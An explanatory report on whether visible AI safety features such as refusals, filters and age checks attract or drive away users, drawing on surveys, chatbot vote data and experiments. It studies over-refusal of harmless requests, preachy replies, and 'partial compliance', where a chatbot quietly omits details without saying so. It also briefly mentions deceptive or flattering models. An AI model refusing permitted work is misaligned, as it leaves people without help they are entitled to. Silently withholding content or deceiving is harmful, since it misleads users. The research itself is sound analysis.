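# Do visible safety features win or lose users for AI products?

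## What a visible safety feature is and how its effect on users can be measured

Visible safeguards are measures to prevent harm that users of AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can notice. For example, a chatbot declines a request, a filter interrupts a conversation, an app asks for proof of age, or a company announces that customers may not use its model for certain purposes. Whether these safeguards attract users or drive them away matters for safety because AI companies compete for users. If safeguards drive users away, companies have a reason to weaken them, whereas if users prefer products with safeguards, companies have a reason to keep them, which reduces the need for regulation. The evidence comes from surveys, votes comparing chatbot replies, conversation logs, and what happened after particular companies tightened, loosened or publicly defended their safeguards.

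Many people worry that competition erodes safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. In February 2026, partly for this reason, Claude's developer Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem: if one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

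*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination between companies and the commercial benefits of reliable systems as forces that can change the outcome of competition. The Anthropic example is also about delay, where a company spends months on safety while a rival ships its product. Users' dislike of safeguards would be a separate pressure, and a company could face either one without the other.

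### What users run into

The most familiar safeguard is the refusal, when a model declines a request. Models sometimes decline because they lack an ability, but only refusals based on safety or company policy count as safeguards. Sometimes a model refuses a harmless request by mistake, which is called a false refusal or over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test set for this problem, counts a refusal as false if a safe and plausible answer exists, which is the definition common among developers. One of its examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

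*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model to reject more of the dangerous requests often makes it reject more of the harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process," an ordinary programming question that looks violent. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in the training examples, which make models more sensitive to superficial cues. These false refusals complicate the measurement of user reactions, because a programmer and a would-be poisoner may receive the same refusal, and losing the programmer as a user doesn't make the product safer.

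A filter works outside the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one machine-learning system checks the main model's input, another checks its output, and either can stop text that breaks the application's rules. The user's experience depends on how the company handles blocked requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, often hands them to a different model. Automated checks run on every request, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When a check flags a request to build malware, for example, the product passes it to a less capable Claude model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the substitute until the user switches back. The checks also cover files, search results and saved memories,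 so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Age checks change the product for a whole group of users. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as hours of use, the account's age and the age the user entered at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. If the system classes an account as a minor's, it blocks content such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the restricted version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, so some adults will presumably meet limits meant for teenagers. Parental controls also let a parent who links accounts set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress, but the parent cannot read the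 chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Companies also limit who may buy a model and what for. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed, and at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Business customers of both versions had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days. Someone who uses Claude to plan dinners will never run into these limits, but may hear about them in the news and can react to a company's public stance without ever being refused.

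Users see little of alignment investment, which is the money and effort spent on making a model act as its developers and users intend. Much of it goes into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards answers that they rate highly. Users notice the refusals that result from this training, but its other effects are mostly the absence of bad behaviour, such as deception, which users cannot observe.

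A heavily filtered product is not necessarily a well-aligned one, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show. Anthropic's automated tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5, and the company expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the two are the same model. The filters changed what customers could get from the model without changing the model itself. A company could also put a strict filter around a model that flatters and misleads people, and its users would then see strict safety measures on a poorly aligned model. Filtering and alignment overlap somewhat, since Anthropic counts cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, and a filter can block the results of that cooperation. Still, users' reactions to a filter are evidence about filters, and it would take a further argument to infer from them whether the market rewards alignment.

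### Staying, leaving and going elsewhere

"Losing users" can mean several things. Churn is the share of users who stop using a product in a given period. If 1,000 people are subscribed at the start of May and 50 of them cancel that month, monthly churn is 5%. Re-engagement is a much shorter-term measure of whether a user sends another message after the model's reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses it to study refusal aversion, users' tendency to disengage after a refusal. Kireyev's method measures only the drop within the conversation. That drop may or may not turn into churn, since a user who abandons a conversation in irritation can return the next morning.

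People also divide their time between products. Economists call regular use of more than one competing product multihoming, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) applies the term to chatbots. How common it is depends on the definition. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users in which four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants as their main tool for different tasks.

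Multihoming, or using several competing products, makes it hard to measure how much usage a product loses because of a safeguard. A user who is refused can take that one request to a less-restricted model (a model or product with fewer refusals or filters than the leading assistants) and keep the original subscription, so the first company's user count does not change. Some less-restricted models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model, often on a private machine where no company counts users. Companion apps, which are built for ongoing personal, romantic or role-play conversation with an AI character, probably work differently, because a user attached to one character may find no substitute elsewhere.

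A stated preference is what people say they want or would pay for, in a survey or a hypothetical choice, while a revealed preference is what they show they want by what they use, buy or leave. The two often differ, sometimes for reasons other than insincerity. Nearly everyone in Zou's survey was concerned about privacy, but whether they took steps to protect it depended mainly on whether they knew how the company used their conversations for training. The same may hold for safeguards, since people can hardly choose a product for a protection they don't know about.

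### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence would be a randomised experiment in which a company gives half its users a safeguard, withholds it from the other half and compares how many leave each group. Kireyev explains that such experiments on refusals are rare because the company would have to deliberately answer risky requests that it should refuse under its own policy, and because the many smaller businesses that rent a model from a large developer can't control how often it refuses.

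That leaves six weaker kinds of evidence. Ordered from least to most closely related to what a company ultimately cares about, they are surveys, votes between two replies, conversation logs, app downloads and uninstalls, market share, and revenue. It is generally harder to tie a change in the later measures to one particular safeguard. Conversation logs are in the middle on both counts, which makes them the most useful single source on refusals. They are nearly useless for measuring the effect of a company's public stance, because they don't show who signed up or stayed away after reading about it.

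Surveys can ask about exactly the feature of interest. Their main weakness is that respondents don't have to act on their answers. Results also depend on who responds. Awan and colleagues recruited largely through Reddit and other technology communities, and about four-fifths of their respondents used AI chat daily, so their results describe enthusiasts. Zou used a paid online panel weighted to resemble American AI users, which addresses the sampling problem but not the main weakness.

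Votes are a step closer to behaviour. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people see replies from two unnamed models to the same prompt and pick the better one. If one reply is a refusal, the vote isolates the reaction to it. But the voter gives up nothing by choosing, and Awan and colleagues observe that such comparisons leave out the price, the interface and much else that decides which product a person uses.

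Conversation logs record what real users asked for and whether they got it. Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would mislead, because people who ask for risky things differ from people who ask for recipes. Kireyev avoids this problem by using the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random. The same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so the difference in what users do next can be attributed to the refusal. The main weakness of this method is that it tracks users for only a short time. Re-engagement is also an ambiguous signal, because users may continue only to rephrase a refused request angrily, or leave because they got a perfect answer.

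Download and uninstall counts are available daily, so analysts can compare them with the timing of an announcement. However, installations are a poor guide to use. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from the app-data firm Apptopia, compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a second chatbot. In all but one pairing of apps, they kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one than before. Uninstalls are also a poor guide, since many people stop using an app without deleting it, and others delete it but continue in a web browser.

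A product can lose market share without losing users if its rivals grow faster. ChatGPT's share of global users had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, when it had 1.1 billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower figures in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. Market share also depends on how a user is defined. In Zou's survey, 77% of respondents had used Gemini in the past month and 25% had it as their primary assistant, and either number could appear in a headline as Gemini's share.

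A company needs revenue to stay in business, and a product with fewer users can earn more of it. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), an analysis from the consultancy Charles River Associates, estimates that in December 2025 Claude had less than 0.5% of the mobile assistant market against about 12.5% for Gemini, yet earned 61% more total mobile revenue. A safeguard that annoyed a few large customers could therefore reduce revenue far more than one that annoyed millions of free users. Revenue also depends on prices, contracts and sales effort, so it is the hardest of the six measures to tie to any one safeguard.

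### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing user numbers before and after a company adds a filter can give a badly wrong estimate of the filter's effect. *Non-experimental Methods*, a World Bank training course by Uckat, lists before-and-after comparisons among the problematic ways of working out what would have happened without a change. Yet much commentary on safeguards concludes that a filter drove users away because they left after it was added.

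Suppose a chatbot company has one million subscribers in each of two countries, A and B, and new sign-ups keep both totals steady up to the start of March. In March the company raises its price from $10 to $13 a month. That month, a rival launches a free product, and the company introduces a content filter, but only in country A for legal reasons.

| | Churn in February | Churn in March | Change |
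|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (price rise, rival, filter) | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| Country B (price rise, rival) | 4% | 9% | +5 points |

Departures in country A, which had the filter, rose from 40,000 in February to 100,000 in March. In country B, which had no filter, they rose by 50,000. Subtracting the second increase from the first, a method called difference in differences, leaves 10,000 departures attributable to the filter, or one percentage point of churn. Looking only at country A would suggest that the filter drove away 60,000 subscribers, six times as many. It could even get the direction of the effect wrong. If churn in country B had reached 11%, the same 100,000 departures in country A would suggest that the filter had persuaded people to stay.

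This correction assumes that user numbers in both countries would have changed in the same way without the filter. If the rival's product worked only in the language of country A, that assumption fails, and the analyst would wrongly attribute users lost to the rival to the filter. The figures for country B also can't separate the effect of the price from the effect of the rival. Companies often switch a safeguard on everywhere in the same week, so there is no country without it to use for comparison. An analyst then has to find another group that the change did not affect, such as adults when a rule applies only to minors, and check that the price rise and the rival's launch affected both groups alike.

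## What users say they want in surveys and choice experiments

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI to be safe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But these questions are about public policy, and people may look for something quite different when they choose a chatbot.

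### Rising use and low trust

Chatbot use has grown quickly among a public wary of AI. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Of these, 63% said AI is advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% weren't sure. Similarly, 64% of respondents chose "too fast" in the Associated Press poll published in October.

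Pew also asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59% answered "not too much" or "none", the same share as in August 2024. In the 18 months between the surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one, but this is unlikely to explain the rise, because the newer wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

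The polling company Morning Consult found that trust in AI has fallen. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes the company's survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026, which included the question "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?"

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a lot | 16% | 15% |
| Trust some | 28% | 22% |
| Trust a little | 29% | 27% |
| Do not trust at all | 27% | 36% |

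In May, 63% trusted AI only a little or not at all. In Morning Consult's own tracking, chatbot use was 49% in April 2026, the same as Pew's figure.

Part of the explanation is that many people who distrust AI don't use it. Among the non-users in Pew's survey, 54% cited worry about their personal information as a major reason for not using AI, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. But if 63% of adults distrust AI and 49% use it, at least 12% must do both. Younger adults use chatbots more than older ones, and they are also more likely to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years (48% of those under 30, against 37% of those aged 50 and over).

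People can also distrust AI companies and still feel able to handle their products, for example by checking a chatbot's answers. Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who trusted a group minus the share who distrusted it, was +16 for respondents themselves and −14 for AI companies.

These polls provide little evidence about whether a company gains users by being visibly careful. Pew offered non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and neither refusals nor a lack of safeguards was among them. Morning Consult's results suggest two obstacles to attracting users with a safety record. Only 13% of adults agreed that AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", so people may not believe an announcement about safety. Many people also have no opinion of the companies. When asked whether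 they trusted each company to do the right thing, 73% had no view on Anthropic and 80% had no view on xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

American attitudes aren't typical either. The share of people who trust ChatGPT exceeds the share who distrust it by 18 points in the United States, 72.5 in India and 80.4 in Nigeria, according to Laughlin. Between April 2025 and April 2026, trust in ChatGPT rose in most of the countries where Morning Consult measured the change, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

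### Which assistants people choose and trust

The June 2026 survey by Zou, who works for the commercial firm Profound, is more informative about the choice between products because it covers which assistants people rely on as well as what they think of them. It defined a respondent's main assistant as the one they used for most of the kinds of task they used AI for. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7%, Microsoft's Copilot for 4% and Grok for 1.8%. Claude was stronger in programming, where it was the first choice for a third of users.

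Respondents also ranked the companies by trustworthiness, and Claude ranked above every larger rival in head-to-head comparisons. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of the 535 who ranked both Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%.

Claude has 7% of the market, far less than it would have if trust determined which assistant people used. One possible reason is that most people haven't used it. Of those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. This 35-point gap was the largest for any assistant, and Zou concludes that challengers like Claude have to earn trust through use.

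Claude's larger gap may reflect lower trust among its non-users rather than higher trust among its users. For ChatGPT, 54% of non-users placed it in their top three, and the 24-point gap implies that about 78% of users did, which is close to the figure for Claude's users. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as Zou acknowledges, because people who already trust a company may be more likely to try its product. Some of Claude's users in June had probably come to it this way during its surge in downloads that spring.

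The survey also doesn't show why people trust Claude. They may have noticed Anthropic's emphasis on safety or found that Claude writes good code. Only the first reason would mean that a safety reputation attracts users.

### What users would pay for privacy

Zou ran a discrete-choice experiment to find out how much particular features matter. In each of six choices, respondents imagined using AI for one of their usual tasks and picked one of two hypothetical plans, or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether the company trained its model on conversations, whether humans reviewed them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because the price and features varied independently and at random, Zou could estimate the effect of each one separately.

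The analysis uses a conditional logit model, which infers from people's choices how much weight they give to each feature. It starts by giving every plan a score:

score = (a × human review) + (b × training) + (c × sponsored answers) + (d × monthly price)

Each of the three features counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. The model then assumes that the probability of choosing plan A over plan B is

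P(A) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and the larger the difference in scores, the more lopsided the choice. A computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the choices people made.

These values have no natural unit, so Zou converts them to dollars by dividing each feature's value by the value for price. Suppose that d is −0.04 and a is −0.448 (both numbers are invented), so each extra dollar lowers a plan's score by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.448. Dividing a by d gives 11.2, so human review lowers the score as much as a price rise of $11.20 a month. People would then split evenly between a $10 plan with human review and a $21.20 plan without it. If both plans cost the same, the formula gives the plan without human review a 61%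 chance of being chosen.

Zou's actual estimates were as follows.

| What users would pay to avoid | All tasks, per month | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | little change | little change |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The order of the three features is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Respondents didn't have to pay, and Zou describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. The estimates also leave out every choice in which the respondent turned down both plans, so people who would never pay for an assistant don't lower them. When respondents gave the main reason for each choice, price was the most common, at 38%, followed by human review at 29%.

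All three features concern privacy or advertising. The experiment didn't include refusals, filters, age checks or any measure of how well a model behaves, so we can't infer from it what users would pay for those. Users would pay most to stop staff from reading their conversations, which might even work against safety, because a company may need staff to read some conversations to investigate suspected misuse.

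### The missing price of safety

No published experiment appears to have measured what users would pay for a safer AI assistant, such as one with a safety rating, a certificate or fewer harmful answers. The closest is a choice experiment without prices. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of AI systems for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness and sustainability. The principle closest to safety was non-maleficence, or avoiding harm.

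Avoiding harm came fifth, behind privacy, fairness, transparency and trust, but the differences were small. The model is the same kind as Zou's, so the formula above can turn its estimates into probabilities. If one system avoided harm and another offered solidarity, the least valued principle, but they were otherwise identical, about 54% of people would choose the first.

That average includes a small group who cared a great deal. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their choices. In the group they labelled "safety conscious", 8% of the sample, the same calculation gives the harm-avoiding system 89%. In the largest group, the "ethically disengaged", 47% of the sample, it gives about 50%. Some of this group may have been clicking at random, which would look the same as indifference.

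Participants gave avoiding harm much more weight in medical treatment than in loans or education, presumably because a medical error could injure them. Those in Australia gave it far more weight than those in China. A chatbot for everyday questions is unlike any of the three settings, so it's hard to say how much avoiding harm would matter there. Because no principle came with a higher price or more refusals, the experiment can't show whether even the safety-conscious group would accept either in return for less harm.

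A better experiment is feasible. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label that identified AI systems with poor data security. They saw each bid's chance of success, and the researchers told them it was in their interest to bid what the label was worth to them. That label concerned privacy, but the same method could measure what people would pay for a label showing how often an assistant gives dangerous advice.

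### From stated concern to behaviour

Until someone runs such an experiment, the main evidence about demand for safety is what people say. For privacy, stated concern was a poor predictor of purchases. More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Part of the gap may exist because users can protect themselves without paying, for example by deleting their history or using temporary chats. The plans in Zou's experiment were also hypothetical, so the guarantees people valued most may not have been for sale.

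Lack of knowledge, which Zou considers the main cause, seems to have made only a modest difference. About 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know had taken 0.34 more of five possible protective steps than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps. Concern does matter, since by that estimate the most worried users would have taken about 0.7 more steps than the least worried. But most users were near the top of the scale, so differences in concern can't explain much of the difference in behaviour. Together, all the factors Zou measured accounted for only 18% of the variation.

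*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) directly compares what people say about safety with how they rate chatbot replies. It analyses data on 1,396 people who took part in a study in late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Safety averaged 80.5, below helpfulness at 89.6 and factual accuracy at 88.7. Participants then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each reply.

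Cautious wording had almost no effect on ratings. A typical increase in the number of caveats and warnings (one standard deviation) changed a reply's rating by 0.05 points out of 100, while a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised it by 5.56 points. Phrases typical of refusals and AI disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points.

The study gives two reasons to think people may mean it when they call safety important. Caveats had almost no relation to how safe participants judged a reply to be, so participants may have wanted safety but not seen caveats as a sign of it. Participants also rated the replies they preferred an average of 85.1 for safety, higher than for any other quality. If most replies already seem safe, safety won't often decide which one people prefer.

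People who said a quality was especially important to them tended to prefer models that other participants saw as strong on it. This result is an average over seven qualities, so it may not hold for safety in particular. If it does, a company could benefit from a model that people see as safe, but adding warnings to its answers wouldn't make people see it that way.

When researchers ask users what annoys them, users mention too much caution more often than too little. Awan and colleagues collected 170 answers about the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots. Invented facts were the most common complaint, at 22.4%, followed by censorship, including refusals of reasonable requests, at 15.3%. These respondents were mostly enthusiasts, and the question favours complaints about refusals because users remember being refused but can't notice harm that a safeguard prevented.

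Safety may also be harder to sell than privacy. A private plan protects the person who buys it, whereas a safeguard against bomb-making instructions mostly protects other people. Choosing an assistant with that safeguard does little for the buyer's own safety as long as a would-be bomber can use one without it. Someone can therefore support mandatory safety standards, as 86% did in the Quinnipiac poll, and without contradiction refuse to pay a dollar more for an assistant that meets them. The argument is weaker for safeguards that protect the user or the user's family. Parental controls protect the buyer's own children, so surveys about child safety may predict purchases better than surveys about misuse.

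## How people judge a refusal beside an answer

On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site ranks models by the results. When one model refuses a request, the other may still answer it, so the votes show how people react to a refusal beside an answer. Because voters write the prompts themselves, a vote against a refusal is a reaction to having their own request turned down, which a survey question about AI safety can't capture.

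Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used these votes to estimate how much a refusal lowers a model's chance of being preferred. Of the 57,477 comparisons in the dataset, Pasch kept the 49,938 that consisted of one prompt and two replies, because in longer conversations a user may rephrase the request or try to trick the model, and the vote then reflects more than the first reply.

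### What a refusal costs in votes

Pasch separated refusals by reason. Ethical refusals are based on safety, law or propriety, as when a model won't explain how to hack a computer. Technical refusals come from a lack of ability or information, as when a model can't look up today's gold price. Pasch also counted disclaimers, in which the model raises a concern but attempts the task anyway. For example, one model wrote that it didn't encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formula the user wanted.

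Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a small language model to sort the rest. The model's labels matched Pasch's on 88% of the hand-labelled replies held back from training. It classed 2.7% of all replies as ethical refusals and 3.2% as technical ones.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
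| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model answered. Ordinary answers won only 36% of the time because almost a third of votes were ties.

Models that refuse a lot may also be worse in other ways, so Pasch ran a regression that adjusts for which models were competing, what kind of reply the other one gave, and how long both replies were. After adjustment, an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Ethical disclaimers lowered it by only 7 points and technical disclaimers by 10. This fits the evidence from rated conversations that caveats and warnings hardly affect how much people like a reply.

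Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem to pass judgement on the user. The difference could also come from the competing reply. A reply that says today's gold price is unavailable may be paired with one that gives a made-up price, and a voter can sensibly prefer the honest reply. A refusal to write a rude joke is usually paired with the kind of joke the user asked for. Voters give no reasons, so their votes can't show which explanation is right.

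### Where the penalty shrinks

Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. It flagged only 30% of them, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the others.

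Refusals won most often on prompts flagged for hate (17%) or illegal activity (15%), and least often on sexual or violent ones (5% each). The hate and sexual content figures are each based on about 40 refusals. The reported win, loss and tie rates for sexual and violent prompts are also identical, which may be a copying error.

Users may forgive refusals of obviously harmful requests even less than these results suggest. The other model is also more likely to refuse such requests, and a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer. Pasch's breakdown by prompt type doesn't separate comparisons between two refusals from comparisons between a refusal and an answer.

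An ethical refusal's chance of winning rose by 9 points with each standard deviation of added length, and by 1.6 points with each standard deviation of added similarity to the user's prompt. Pasch concludes that users appreciate reasons and alternatives. But longer replies of all kinds did better, by 7.9 points per standard deviation, and the estimate for refusals is too imprecise to show that length helped them more. Voters may like long replies regardless of what the extra words contain.

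### An experiment with five kinds of reply

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the wording of chatbot replies to find out what effect it has. They had 480 Americans each rate eight replies on scales from 1 to 7. Participants put neutral-looking questions to four chatbots, and the researchers assigned them an innocent or a malicious motive for each question. For example, participants asked for classic jokes either to fill a coffee-table book or to adapt them to offend people. Half the participants got full answers when their motive was innocent and some form of refusal when it was malicious, and the other half got the reverse.

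Refusals took four forms. A flat refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection declined but offered related, safer information. In the fourth, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, the chatbot talked about the subject in general terms and left out anything specific enough to act on, without saying it had done so. The average ratings were as follows.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
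|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points and a flat refusal by almost 3.5. Adding a reason or an alternative to the refusal recovered only about a fifth of the drop.

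Much of the advantage of partial compliance may come from concealment. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with reasons, although the chatbot was deliberately vague and didn't tell them so. Users are unlikely to resent a safeguard they don't notice. They may also mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one, which could be a problem for someone who legitimately needs the details. If a company kept users happy by adopting partial compliance, that wouldn't show that users accept visible safeguards, because the company would have made its safeguard less visible.

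Zheng and colleagues' published estimates seem to contradict their conclusion that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals than people with innocent ones. Adding up all the terms that apply to each group gives an average satisfaction with flat refusals of about 2.4 for people with malicious motives and 1.7 for people with innocent ones. For partial compliance, the average is 4.1 in both groups. If this reading is right, the experiment and Pasch's votes both show that people mind a refusal less when there is a good reason for it, but still mind it a lot.

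At the end, participants chose which of four kinds of request chatbots should refuse: those that lead to offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, violations of privacy, or false information. They tolerated some kinds more than others. But when they judged particular replies, the motive behind the request explained only 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the reply, while the form of the reply explained about 22%. Full answers averaged 6.0 for appropriateness and flat refusals averaged 3.6.

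The choice of questions probably explains some of this. One asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, and in the malicious version, the person asking was writing a misleading advertisement for a fad diet. Refusing to discuss balanced diets would look strange whatever the person's motive. The researchers also screened every reply for harmful content, so no participant compared a refusal with a dangerous answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about refusals of harmless-looking requests than about refusals in general. Participants were also playing a role, and they lost nothing when a chatbot refused.

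### OpenAI's move to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a new kind of safety training meant to replace many refusals with limited answers. Earlier models had learned to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this goes wrong. The older model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

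The new method judges the reply instead of the request. During training, one automated grader scores each reply for helpfulness and another scores it for safety, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the two scores multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a dangerous question gets three possible replies, scored here with invented numbers. A full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6, and training moves the model towards it. A refusal can also score well for helpfulness if it gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives.

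To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completions and the other using refusals. Three to five reviewers compared the two versions' replies to each of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. The gap in helpfulness was similar between GPT-5 and o3 (56% to 32%), though those models differ in many other ways.

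This is good evidence that a company can make refusals less annoying without making its model less safe. It doesn't show that users like safe completions as much as full answers, because neither version was trained to answer everything. The reviewers were also judging other people's requests, and they may have been more patient with a limited answer than someone who needed the full one.

Some safe completions are closer than others to the partial compliance that Zheng's participants preferred. GPT-5 answered the pyrotechnics question by apologising, declining to give the details, and pointing to professional standards. In Zheng's experiment that would count as redirection, which participants liked far less. For less dangerous requests, a safe completion can be a general overview without a refusal, which is closer to partial compliance.

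### Refusals and preachy replies in 2026

Users kept complaining after the change. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its March announcement of a new default model for everyday chats, OpenAI acknowledges feedback that the previous version sometimes refused questions it could safely answer or sounded "overly cautious or preachy". In one example, a user wants help calculating the path of an arrow shot over a very long distance. The old model began with a long account of what it couldn't help with, while the new one began by asking about the bow. OpenAI calls the reduction in unnecessary refusals significant but doesn't quantify it, although it reports that factual errors fell by up to 26.8%.

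OpenAI then went in the opposite direction on cybersecurity, reporting that GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It accepted that this could hinder legitimate users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5. The tenfold figure doesn't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

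OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats, and that it handled harmful requests more safely. The tests used deliberately difficult prompts and left out ChatGPT's additional filters, so the results don't show how often ordinary users meet a refusal. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so it can be stricter with them while being more permissive with most people.

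The independent study *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models word their refusals by sending 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six developers. The models refused 77% of the time. They justified 70% of these refusals by calling the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, and cited the company's rules in only 6%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

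Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI's refusals became more moralising between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3. OpenAI's account could still be true, because it describes sensitive questions that deserve an answer, whereas Li and colleagues mostly used prompts that don't. More worryingly, about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm criticised the request, even though clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

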